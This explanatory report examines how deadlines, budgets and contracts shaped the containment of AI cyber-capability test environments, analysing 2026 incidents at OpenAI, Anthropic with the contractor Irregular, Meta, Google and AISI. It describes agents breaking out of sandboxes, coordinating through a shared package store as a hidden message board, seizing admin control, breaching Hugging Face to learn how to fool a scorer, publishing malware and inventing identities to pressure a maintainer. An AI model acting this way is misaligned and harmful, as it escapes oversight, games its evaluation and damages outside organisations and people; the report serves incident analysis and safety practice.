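# How organisational incentives affect the rigour of AI capability testing

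## What is a test environment for AI capabilities, and what makes it rigorous?

A capability evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do at its best, rather than how it usually behaves. The companies that build the most advanced models, often called frontier models, run these tests before release to learn, for example, how much a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack. Many of the tests now involve agents, which are models that work towards a goal over many steps using tools such as a command line or a browser. An agent needs something to work on, so the tester builds a test environment made up of the computers, software, network rules, tasks, scoring and monitoring that the model operates within.

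In summer 2026, two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, and a government tester, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), each disclosed that agents under test had acted against real systems outside the test. Because all three employ skilled engineers and know the risks well, the incidents raise the question of how deadlines, budgets, staffing and contracts affect the care taken over test environments.

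### One evaluation from start to finish

A cyber evaluation begins with the choice of tasks. The simplest kind is a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the tester hides a secret string, the flag, on a machine and the agent has to break in and fetch it. A cyber range is larger, a simulated network on which the agent must chain many steps together. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) presents 898 tasks and describes its method in unusual detail. Each task starts from a flaw in real software. Of these, 520 come from ordinary programs, 185 from the JavaScript engine in Google's browser and 193 from the core of the Linux operating system. The agent receives the program, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, and must turn these into a working attack that runs code the system should not allow.

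The tester then builds a sandbox, an isolated computing space meant to stop the agent's actions from reaching other systems. In ExploitGym, the vulnerable program sits in its own container, a walled-off package of software, and the agent can reset it to a clean state after breaking it. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, a set of free tools that several other testers have adopted, distinguishes three kinds of isolation: limits on the agent's tools, barriers between the sandbox and the machine that hosts it, and limits on the network. The model runs outside the sandbox, and the testing software passes the model's commands into it.

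Evaluators need to decide the network rules for each evaluation separately. OpenAI's technical report on the July 2026 incident describes a shared research system in which some tests were meant to have no internet access, while others had a limited browser or could install software from an internal copy of public libraries. The company set these rules by weighing security against usefulness, based on its understanding of the threat at the time. AISI allowed more access in the cyber range described in its *Incident Report* (2026), deliberately leaving the open internet available because a capable human attacker would have it too.

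Next the tester lowers the model's safeguards. A released model usually has filters that block dangerous requests, and it is also trained to refuse some of them. Reduced-safeguard testing removes some or all of this protection to measure the model's full ability. In tests by Wang and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 120 of the 898 tasks without the filters. With OpenAI's default filters on, every attempt failed, and in 88.2% of cases the filters stopped the agent before it had used any tools. This second result doesn't show what the model could do for someone who found a way past the filters, or for a customer with permission to work without them. Such customers exist. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos share one underlying model, and that Fable 5 adds safeguards that hand risky requests to a weaker model.

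So there is a good reason to remove the safeguards, but the environment must then contain behaviour that the filters would otherwise block. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) states that testing without safeguards is safe only if the evaluation is properly contained, and that the safeguards on Anthropic's public models would have blocked the behaviour it reports. The model's own training may still restrain it, but testers often run these evaluations before anyone knows how capable the model is or how it will act. AISI concluded that containment should not depend on a model choosing to stay within bounds.

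The agent then runs, usually many times. A run is one attempt by a model at one task. Wang and colleagues allowed one two-hour run per task. With GPT-5.5, each run cost an estimated average of about $35, or roughly $31,000 for the full set. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the best performer with 157 successes, was still improving when the researchers extended the limit to six hours. AISI's researchers found the same pattern on cyber ranges in *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, where a tenfold increase in the computing budget raised performance by up to 59%. A test with a small time or computing budget can therefore understate what a model can do, even if the test has no flaws.

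Scoring a test can require judgement as well as an automatic check. In ExploitGym, the agent has to submit a flag that it can reach only by running unauthorised code. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, but in 90 of those cases it had attacked a different, often easier flaw. The researchers therefore used AI judges to check whether the agent had exploited the intended flaw in each successful run. The judges read the transcript, which records the model's reasoning, actions and outputs. When tested against human experts on 58 transcripts, one judge agreed with the experts every time and the other made two mistakes, both in the agent's favour. For most models, the researchers used both judges and sent disagreements to people. For the two models tested in collaboration with Anthropic, including Mythos Preview, they used only the judge that had made the mistakes. This probably changed the totals little,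 but it shows that a practical arrangement with a developer can affect how a published result is checked.

Transcripts also reveal reward hacking, where an agent earns a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, searched past tests at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body. They found agents that looked up answers online and agents that crashed a server instead of exploiting the particular flaw the task called for. On one internal benchmark, at least 4.8% of the logs contained a success achieved by cheating. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* acknowledges that reading everything by hand was not feasible, so the centre used AI reviewers. AISI does review transcripts by hand, with automated help, for the capability results it publishes.

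Finally, to make sense of a score, a reader needs the report to give the time limit, the number of attempts, the state of the safeguards and the exact version of the model. For example, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI later reported that a later version of the same model did so in 6 of 10.

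### Containment, security and realism

A rigorous environment produces results that mean what readers think they mean, without harming anyone outside the test. Containment is how well the environment keeps a model's actions within the intended limits. The simplest containment failure is leaving a connection open by mistake. In the runs Anthropic disclosed in July, a misunderstanding between the company and Irregular, an outside testing firm, left machines connected to the internet although the model was told in its instructions that it had no access.

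Security means protecting the environment, its credentials, its answers and the model itself from tampering and theft. AISI found a modest security failure when it asked an agent to explore a sandbox and learn what it could. AISI had closed off the outside network, apart from the channel to the language model. The agent still worked out details that would help an attacker: which organisation was running the test, the operator's full name and the layout of part of AISI's cloud systems. Some of the clues were domain names left in the network settings.

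Realism is how closely a test resembles the conditions to which its results will be applied. AISI's ranges for Mythos Preview had no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms, so AISI could not tell whether it would succeed against a well-defended network. Wang and colleagues ran their main test with standard software defences switched off, then repeated the solved tasks with the defences on. Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45, and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21. Both sets of figures are correct, but only the second test resembles an attack on a properly configured machine. A model can also behave less representatively when it suspects it is being tested.

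Improving one of these qualities may damage another. For instance, internet access makes a cyber test more realistic but harder to contain. Some checks, however, help in several ways. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists what the company now asks of outside cyber testers: no internet access by default, verification of that setting before every evaluation, a check that each task has a solution, clear instructions about what is off limits, and live monitoring that can end a run. Checking that each task has a solution makes the score more accurate, since failing an impossible task proves nothing about ability. It also protects people outside the test, because agents that cannot finish a task as intended often look for another way. All of these measures take staff time without producing results any sooner.

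### Who runs the tests, and what depends on them

Developers test their own models and also bring in outside testers, meaning any company, non-profit or government body that evaluates a model it did not develop. Irregular is a commercial contractor that builds cyber scenarios for several developers. METR is a non-profit. Anthropic cited METR's work in the system card for Mythos 5, the document released with the model, to support its own conclusions about the model's research ability. AISI and CAISI are government institutes. University researchers also build tests, often with help from industry. For example, academics designed ExploitGym, while staff at the developers gave feedback, arranged access to models and helped run some of the experiments.

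Outside testers bring scenarios and a degree of independence that a developer lacks, but they rely on the developer for access to an unreleased model and permission to switch off its filters. Responsibility can be hard to assign when one organisation supplies the model and the instructions and another supplies the machines, as with Anthropic and Irregular.

Firms use capability tests to judge when a model needs stronger safeguards, according to *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the industry's own association, the Frontier Model Forum. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes one example. Astra scored 100% on a published benchmark, but OpenAI worried that the model might have had access to the answers beforehand, so the company built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Based on the results and expert assessments, OpenAI placed Astra in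 its highest category of cyber risk, "Critical". It delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, and restricted access to the most advanced cyber functions. OpenAI released the model on 3 September 2026, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

A test that understates a model's ability could lead a developer to release the model with too little protection, which may mostly harm other people. Overstating the ability could lead the developer to delay a product or block legitimate customers for no reason, and the developer itself would then lose time and sales.

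### The incentive problem

An incentive is anything that makes a course of action more or less attractive to a person or organisation. Money is the obvious example, but deadlines, the wish for recognition, a team's limited budget and the fear of blame are incentives too. For example, if an engineer holds up an evaluation to check a network setting, colleagues notice the delay at once, but the engineer has little to show for it if the setting turns out to be correct.

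Capability testers often have little time. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes a typical turnaround of 48 to 72 hours for thousands of simulations or more across several models. A speaker in the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* recalls that pre-release access often left only a short window to gather information. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* warns that checking for cheating delays reliable results, and that pressure to keep pace with faster releases may make the necessary verification difficult.

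Skimping on checks matters more because readers mostly can't see it. A score from a carefully verified environment looks the same as one from a careless environment, and there is no agreed standard to judge it by. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) observed that the field had yet to agree on what a good evaluation is. In January 2026, CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* still described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". The July 2026 best-practice document from NAAIMES, an international network of government AI institutes, leaves sandbox configuration to other guidance.

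Even the tester may miss a failure. Irregular says incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. At that rate, someone who read 1,000 random transcripts would have at most about a 1 in 10 chance of finding an incident. Anthropic has said it generally ran automated reviews after the tests, and on only a sample of transcripts. An organisation can go a long time without any sign that its checks are inadequate, which makes it easy to believe they are good enough.

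When a failure occurs, much of the harm can fall on people who had no part in the test, which economists call an externality. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations affected by the incidents it reported in July, and neither had noticed the intrusion. The affected organisations gained nothing from the evaluation and had no say in how it was set up. Testers also bear some of the harm, through investigations, embarrassment and suspended work. OpenAI, for example, paused certain training for two weeks after its own incident. This gives testers a reason to take care, but they may take less care than they would if they bore all of the harm.

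None of this proves that incentives caused any particular failure. People also make mistakes because they don't know better, or because a judgment that was once sound is now out of date. AISI says it allowed open internet access because it had accepted the risk with earlier models and did not revisit the decision quickly enough as capabilities grew. Incentives may still affect how soon anyone revisits such a decision, since a review takes time from the next evaluation and leaving things alone has no immediate downside. Telling whether incentives or honest mistakes were responsible requires finding out who knew about a weakness, what they would have lost by acting on it, and who had the authority to stop the test.

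## How did OpenAI's test environment fail in 2026, and which decisions mattered?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents were working on ExploitGym, the set of hacking tasks described above, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. They got out through flaws in a software service that many of OpenAI's experiments shared. More than six weeks before the break-in, OpenAI staff had noticed agents reaching the internet.

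Most of the public evidence about OpenAI's decisions comes from the technical report it published on 26 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with the research group Redwood Research and published the same day, gives independent evidence of what the agents did. OpenAI set the period the investigators could examine and did not ask them to check its own account, so their work can't confirm who at the company knew what.

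The table compares four signals with the first step OpenAI is known to have taken to contain the activity. Times are in UTC.

| Signal | First known step to contain it | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May: an internal team sees disallowed internet access | OpenAI opens a security incident on 5 July, after an outage | About 40 days |
| 27 June: a monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff let the run continue | OpenAI takes the shared service offline on 5 July | 8 days |
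| Late on 4 July: the shared service fails | OpenAI takes it offline on 5 July | About a day |
| 19 July, 12:03: a monitoring tool raises an alert | Responders begin stopping the runs at 17:37 | 5 hours 34 minutes |

### Why the environment had a shared service

An agent often needs to install software to do a task. OpenAI had the test machines fetch packages from its own store, which ran on JFrog's commercial product Artifactory, rather than directly from the public internet. OpenAI says it chose this setup to make the system more reliable and to reduce direct contact with the outside world, so the service that failed was partly a security measure.

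However, the package store, Artifactory, needed its own internet connection to fetch packages. Many training and evaluation jobs used the store at the same time with the same login, so a weakness in it could affect a large part of OpenAI's research at once. METR understands that Artifactory isn't designed to keep users' activity apart, so agents that were supposed to work alone could see traces of one another.

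A separate store for each evaluation, filled in advance and cut off from the internet, would have avoided much of this risk. But staff would have had to build and maintain each one, and agents couldn't have installed anything the staff hadn't foreseen. After the incident, OpenAI changed how it balanced security against usefulness and removed Artifactory from the environment. When it first disclosed the incident, OpenAI (2026) said that its new controls came "at the cost of research velocity". So the shared service had practical value, but OpenAI could give it up once it saw the danger differently.

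### The first sighting, around 26 May

The problems began during training, before the July evaluations. In early May, OpenAI accidentally gave some agents tasks they couldn't complete. One spreadsheet task relied on online files, but the agent had no internet access. Agents began leaving notes for each other in the package store, using it as a message board. On 26 May, agents used the store to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed instances of disallowed internet access.

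This team knew that a boundary had failed. OpenAI hasn't said which team it was, whom it told or whether it proposed a fix. It does say that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still didn't know about the message board in early July. Acting in May would have meant interrupting training or restricting a service that many other jobs relied on. OpenAI hasn't quantified that disruption, and its account doesn't mention anyone weighing it.

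The delay may also have affected the next model. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), a chronology based on a talk by OpenAI staff at the Black Hat security conference, reports that OpenAI started training a "highly persistent" experimental model on 11 June. The new model had access to the same package store, including the notes that earlier agents had left there. OpenAI later identified an internal research model trained in this period as the main driver of the Hugging Face attack.

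In one of the training runs behind that model, OpenAI found that agents increasingly probed the systems around them when their intended tools didn't work. Some received a reward for completing the task this way, which made them more likely to try it again. It's hard to know how much the open package store contributed, since agents also learned to probe in tasks unrelated to it, but closing it in May would have removed the notes and one place where agents could practise probing. An unrepaired test environment can therefore do more harm than bad test results, because models trained in it may learn to exploit it.

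### The alert of 27 June

On 27 June, a cybersecurity tool alerted OpenAI that something was scanning the network inside its research environment. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that agents were using the package store as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

By this point, the responders knew which evaluation was responsible and that its agents were using the package store in unintended ways. They may not have known that agents had gained administrator control of the store the previous evening, since OpenAI reports finding evidence of this only on 5 July. The agents kept that control for about nine days. Many experiments shared the store, so stopping the evaluation on 27 June might not have removed every agent with access, but it would have stopped the ones that responders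 had just identified.

If OpenAI had stopped, it would have lost unfinished attempts and received its results later, but it hasn't said how much it would have lost. The ExploitGym designers' estimate of about $35 a run is a poor guide because OpenAI gave some of its agents far more reasoning time than its customers can buy, and it hasn't said how many agents were running in June.

The later stoppage was much larger. On 25 July, OpenAI shut down all training and use of the research model and also paused training on models intended for release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold in late August, and describes "significant cost and delays to frontier research". The on-call staff couldn't foresee this. They had to weigh a certain, fairly small loss against a harm that might never happen, and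 a fair judgment of their advice would have to consider how often similar alerts had turned out to be harmless, a figure OpenAI hasn't published.

It also has not published the reasons for the advice. The staff may have thought that network scanning was normal in a hacking test, or that the activity would stay within the research network. Both explanations fit the known facts, but no source confirms either. It is also unclear whether anyone senior reviewed the decision.

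### The outage and the restart, 4–7 July

Late on 4 July, the agents overloaded the package store and it stopped working. The next day, responders found an unauthorised user account and other changes that only an administrator could have made. They opened a security incident at 19:50 and had a rebuilt store online by 01:16 the next morning. OpenAI revoked the agents' credentials, removed the shared login from new jobs, blocked the weaknesses it knew about and limited the requests agents could make. It also reported the main flaw to JFrog.

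This quick repair had some effect, and three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt store failed on 6 July. OpenAI believed it had solved the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 on 8 July, no more than a day after the restart.

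The responders had treated the problem mainly as faulty software. Fixing the known flaws and carrying on would have made sense if the software had been the only problem. But agents had been finding ways around their limits since May and sharing what they learned, so there was good reason to expect them to look for another way out. OpenAI says that nobody had yet understood these wider implications, and that the leaders handling the incident didn't know about the message board. Yet the internal team had seen an agent using the board in May, and responders had described it on 27 June. The company therefore had the information it needed, but that information apparently hadn't reached the people deciding how to respond.

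Jake Williams, a security expert quoted in IANS Research's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), is more critical, arguing that the security team clearly knew agents were exploiting Artifactory and calling its failure to add monitoring "nothing short of negligence". OpenAI's list of the repairs it made on 5 and 6 July supports part of this criticism, because it includes new restrictions but no new monitoring. Even without knowing about the message board, the responders knew that agents had taken over the store once, so closer monitoring would have been a sensible precaution. Whether the omission was legally negligent is harder to judge and depends partly on what other companies were doing at the time.

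Waiting longer before the restart would have delayed the test results. OpenAI hasn't said how urgently it needed them or who approved the restart. It says it had tested and validated the sandbox, but it hasn't said whether it tested the rebuilt store before 7 July. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents across several models in the new runs. A smaller trial would have limited the possible damage, but it might not have revealed the problem, because the agents together did some things that none could have done alone.

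### The breach and its discovery, 8–21 July

Agents obtained confidential data from Hugging Face's systems early on 11 July, just over three days after they regained internet access. By 13 July they had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of its code. METR estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 joined the attack. OpenAI launched more groups of agents on 10 and 11 July, while the attack was under way.

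No one at OpenAI knew about the attack, so no one had to decide whether to stop it. Earlier choices about how to run the evaluation mattered more, including how long to let the agents work. OpenAI gave them a large reasoning budget to find the upper limit of their abilities, and later found that agents with more reasoning were more likely to join the message board. A large budget gives an agent more time to look for ways out, particularly if its task is impossible, so the more thorough test needed stronger containment.

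OpenAI also left out of its internal version of ExploitGym a check that the published version includes, on how agents obtained the flags. The agents had worked out how to generate the flags without solving the tasks, but they expected the scorer to check their method. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Because the internal version had no such check, the attack could not have improved their scores.

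The missing check also made the test less accurate, since ExploitGym's designers had found that many of GPT-5.5's captured flags came from attacks on a flaw other than the intended one. OpenAI's scorer could therefore have overstated its models' ability at the intended tasks, even if no agent had left the sandbox. The company hasn't explained why it left the check out.

Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion itself. It disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

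OpenAI's own alert came at 12:03 on 19 July, after its monitoring tool detected unusual activity linked to the package store. Agents had first taken data from Hugging Face more than eight days earlier. Between the alert and 14:43, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. After the alert, they also gained full control of one of the machines running the package store before responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37. OpenAI now requires staff to stop runs within 30 minutes of its most severe alerts unless they can show a false alarm. Stopping the runs that quickly on 19 July could have prevented this.

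At first, the responders didn't connect the alert with Hugging Face. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company so it could replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to an attack on its systems, and the two companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced that it was responsible on 21 July, two days after its alert and five days after Hugging Face's disclosure.

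OpenAI told the public fairly quickly once it understood what had happened, but it took longer to shut down the models. The company reported on 23 July that it had stopped all work involving the family of research models, then found another version still in use and shut it down on 29 July. It is now building tools that can stop evaluations across the company by type of task or agent.

### The monitoring OpenAI did not use

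Before the incident, OpenAI had a system for monitoring chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons about its next steps. It used this system on many major training runs and most internal coding agents, but not on the evaluations that led to the attack. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have caught the first relevant activity and sent an urgent alert to on-duty security staff more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face.

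This is plausible, because the agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning. But OpenAI acknowledges that it improved the monitor using lessons from the incident, and a monitor adjusted to recognise one attack will do well on that attack but may do worse on the next. The company hasn't said how many false alarms the system would have produced across tens of thousands of agents, and staff who receive too many tend to ignore them.

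It's also unclear which activity would have triggered the alert. Agents reached the internet more than three days before they first took data from Hugging Face, so just over a day's warning would have come well after containment had failed. Someone could still have prevented the break-in by stopping the evaluation, but staff might not have acted on the warning. On 27 June, an alert reached the right staff two weeks before the attack, and they let the run continue.

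OpenAI had also removed other protections besides the filters that block hacking requests. Its commercial products give models general instructions that encourage them to stay within bounds, but these evaluations used simpler ones. In later experiments, the company found that agents were more than 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding infrastructure when it used ChatGPT's instructions and supporting software. This precaution looks easy to adopt, but OpenAI hasn't reported whether it also lowered the agents' scores. If it did, the test would no longer measure their full ability.

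### What OpenAI has left unexplained

On 26 August, OpenAI described its own response in two slightly different ways. The technical report says that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while the accompanying post says they "should have". Only the post accepts that the company ought to have acted sooner, and its wording fits the record better, since staff had seen disallowed internet access in May and traced the June alert to a particular evaluation.

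OpenAI also has not published the exact prompt it gave the agents. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that developers can change ExploitGym's standard prompts, and that OpenAI did not respond to a question about this. According to METR's summary, the instructions clearly told agents to use only the intended flaw and warned that other methods would fail. This shows that the agents knew they were breaking the rules of the task, but not whether OpenAI had told them to stay off the internet or what to do if a task seemed impossible. Without the prompt, outsiders can't judge how much difference clearer instructions might have made.

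One news report does describe pressure to meet a release date. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of a New York Times article from 29 September, which draws on internal messages and two employees' accounts. The employees had warned executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. They say the executives replied that tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. They also say the company added no security measures.

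If this account is right, commercial pressure influenced at least one decision about monitoring. However, the published opening doesn't connect the executives' reply to the advice of 27 June or the restart on 7 July. The research model that led the attack was never meant for release, although OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, in the same set of evaluations. The evidence that release dates influenced OpenAI is therefore stronger for the general lack of monitoring than for its decisions after an alert.

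OpenAI may have to reveal more. Senator Josh Hawley sent the company 16 questions and called it reckless to continue testing after detecting the behaviour (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to testify at a Senate hearing on 30 September (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Liu also reports that the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology has sued OpenAI, accusing it of breaking California's computer-access law. OpenAI says the suit is without merit.

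Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, and 15 states have told it to preserve its documents. European law may be less help because its duty to report serious incidents applies once a developer has placed a model on the market, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, and OpenAI never did so with the model that led the attack. Any surviving messages between the on-call staff on 27 June would be especially useful because they could show whether the staff misjudged the danger or felt unable to stop the test.

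## Did outside testers do better?

OpenAI sells models, so it has a commercial reason to finish its tests quickly. If such pressure fully explained weak test environments, a government institute with nothing to sell should do better. In summer 2026, a commercial contractor and a government institute both discovered that models had attacked real systems during their cyber evaluations, which allows a rough check of this prediction.

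The contractor is Irregular, based in Tel Aviv, and the institute is AISI. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* reports that Irregular raised $80 million from investors in September 2025 and that its clients include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Irregular and AISI both set capture-the-flag challenges for models without their usual cyber filters, and both tested Anthropic's Mythos 5. The main difference is that AISI intended its machines to be online, while Irregular's were online by mistake.

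### Irregular's open connection

A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular left machines online, although Anthropic had told Claude it was offline. Anthropic says neither company knew about the connection until late July. Anthropic's instructions also set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag.

Neither company has explained what the misunderstanding was. Irregular may have thought Anthropic wanted internet access, or each company may have assumed the other had checked. There is some support for the first possibility, because Irregular says controlled internet access is sometimes essential for a realistic test and promises a clearer process for agreeing on each setup with customers. But it also says the access was unintentional.

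A misunderstanding with one customer can't fully explain the incidents, because models from OpenAI, Meta and Google also reached the internet during Irregular's tests. OpenAI (2026) says its models, too, had instructions ruling out internet access, and that Irregular linked the incidents at other companies to the same testing environment. This suggests a fault in something several customers shared. Someone could have found it by trying to reach an outside address from the agent's machine before a run. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) quotes Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, who called keeping models offline a matter of "basic control measures".

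A second mistake made the open connection more dangerous. One of Irregular's scenarios tested whether a model could help a malicious employee steal data from a medium-sized company. Irregular made up a name for the company, but a real website already used it. In OpenAI's test, a model mistook the real site for its target, broke in through a basic weakness and used credentials it found there. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 attacked a real company after a similar mix-up. Irregular says that it had also given the models the simulated target's internal addresses, and that the vast majority of runs stayed inside the simulation.

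Irregular says it usually checks that an invented domain name is not already taken. It blames "human oversight" for this failure, but adds that the real domain was not widely known and that new domains appear all the time. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist quoted in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, objects that these are three different causes: a failed process, an unavoidable limitation and an accident of timing. Irregular now proposes to recheck names before every run. Woodward thinks this would directly help only if the domain became a problem after Irregular had designed the test. A repeat check could also catch a name that someone missed the first time, but probably not if it used the same search.

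### How long the attacks went unnoticed

Anthropic first searched 141,006 runs and found three incidents involving six runs. Four of the runs involved attacks on the company that shared the fictional target's name. In another, Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 real systems installed. In the sixth, an unreleased research model broke into an unrelated company's application and stopped after identifying the target as real.

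In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 had attacked outside systems in January. This brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic says its first search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also turned out to have internet access. So even after a large review, the company did not know which of its tests had been online.

The January attack went unnoticed for about seven months, and the earliest of the other three attacks, in April, for about three months. Each of the seven runs involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so anyone watching live would have had plenty of time to step in. Anthropic accepts that live monitoring and checking the connection beforehand would have helped reveal the problem sooner, and that both companies could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

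The attacks came to light through an unrelated incident. Anthropic began its search on 23 July because OpenAI had just disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July, and two days later Irregular told OpenAI about OpenAI's own case. Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular says it informed all four customers in late July, though in Anthropic's account the first warning went from Anthropic to Irregular. Several of the world's best-funded AI companies had been using the results of these tests, and apparently none had noticed the open connection through its routine checks.

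Time pressure may be part of the reason. A 34-hour run would use up nearly half of Irregular's longest typical turnaround, leaving little time to read the transcript. But deadlines don't explain everything, because Irregular chose the company's name when it designed the scenario, not during a customer's test. The connection problem also affected tests months apart, so someone could have checked for it between jobs. Irregular hasn't said whether it had assigned staff to such checks or whether any customer had asked for them.

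The two companies also disagree about how far the fault extended. Irregular says the issue came from "a single evaluation scenario" and that its customers' disclosures are not materially separate incidents. Anthropic says each of its first three incidents involved a different fictional scenario. If Anthropic is right, the fault probably lay in settings shared by several scenarios, and correcting one scenario would not have been enough. Irregular has not published the total number of incidents, which would help settle the question.

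### What Meta and Google disclosed

Meta has published little about its own case. The nearest thing to a primary account is a spokesperson's statement of 5 August, which Willison (2026) reproduces in part in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. The spokesperson said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given one of Meta's models internet access, and that the model had exploited a weakness at another company. ComplexDiscovery notes that Meta has not confirmed a news report that the model, Muse Spark 1.1, also altered the other company's internal systems. On 7 August, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) sent Meta a letter questioning, among other things, how it authorises tests with reduced safeguards. Meta hasn't published the date of the test, so outsiders can't tell how long the breach went unnoticed.

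Google took longer to disclose its breaches. Its Gemini models broke into three companies' systems in May, during a test that Irregular ran. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Willison's *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”* (2026), Google says that each time, the model stopped once it had worked out that the systems were real. *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that Google learned of the breaches at the end of July but felt that they did not require public disclosure. Google confirmed them on 18 September, after the Journal contacted it.

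Irregular's own account, published in August, was therefore incomplete. The company said it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers", but Google had not yet commented, and readers could not tell that a fourth customer was involved. Irregular said it had timed the post out of respect for its customers' processes. That may be a normal business courtesy, but it meant a customer's silence could also limit what the public learned about the tester.

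### AISI's deliberate choice

AISI's staff had deliberately given the agents internet access, partly so that they could download tools. The evaluation compared a new cyber range with an existing one, using seven models in a total of 122 runs. Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of those runs.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 out-of-bounds actions, across 9 of its 43 runs (about one in five). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented identities to pressure the volunteer maintainer, who refused the code. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, but it admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier. Some of the people who were vigilant were strangers who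 had never agreed to take part in a test.

AISI's main explanation is that it was too slow to revisit a risk it had accepted with weaker models. It could have restricted access, since it already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, and its own guidelines recommend fitting the sandbox to the test. The cyber ranges were an exception that had once seemed reasonable, and AISI apparently did not reconsider it when a much more capable model arrived. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. This may help because the person who wants access now has to make the case, rather than a colleague who is worried about it.

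The instructions were also incomplete. OpenAI says AISI's prompt identified the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as off limits, but did not explain how the agents could use the open internet. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe the challenge had no permitted solution. Other agents went out of bounds even with the right instructions, so this mistake can explain only part of the behaviour. Irregular may have had a similar problem. Anthropic says it had never tested its models on a cyber exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution, which suggests that at least one of Irregular's challenges was of this kind.

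AISI detected the activity on the morning of 28 July, when its security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. Within about an hour of the alert, AISI had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. OpenAI took more than five and a half hours to begin stopping runs after its alert on 19 July.

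AISI was less successful at noticing the problem. The unsanctioned activity had begun up to three days before AISI detected it, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. Its general monitoring caught the agent partly by luck, because the agent had switched to Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. An agent using ordinary connections might have gone unnoticed for longer.

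AISI says it did not anticipate behaviour of this extent and severity. Willison finds it unsurprising because AISI had combined open internet access with disabled filters. He has a point about the attacks on real systems, since the agents had hacking tasks and no technical barrier kept them inside the range. The invented identities and the pressure on a real person were harder to predict, and AISI says it had never seen agents target real people in this way. But staff could have limited which sites an agent could reach without predicting the method it would use.

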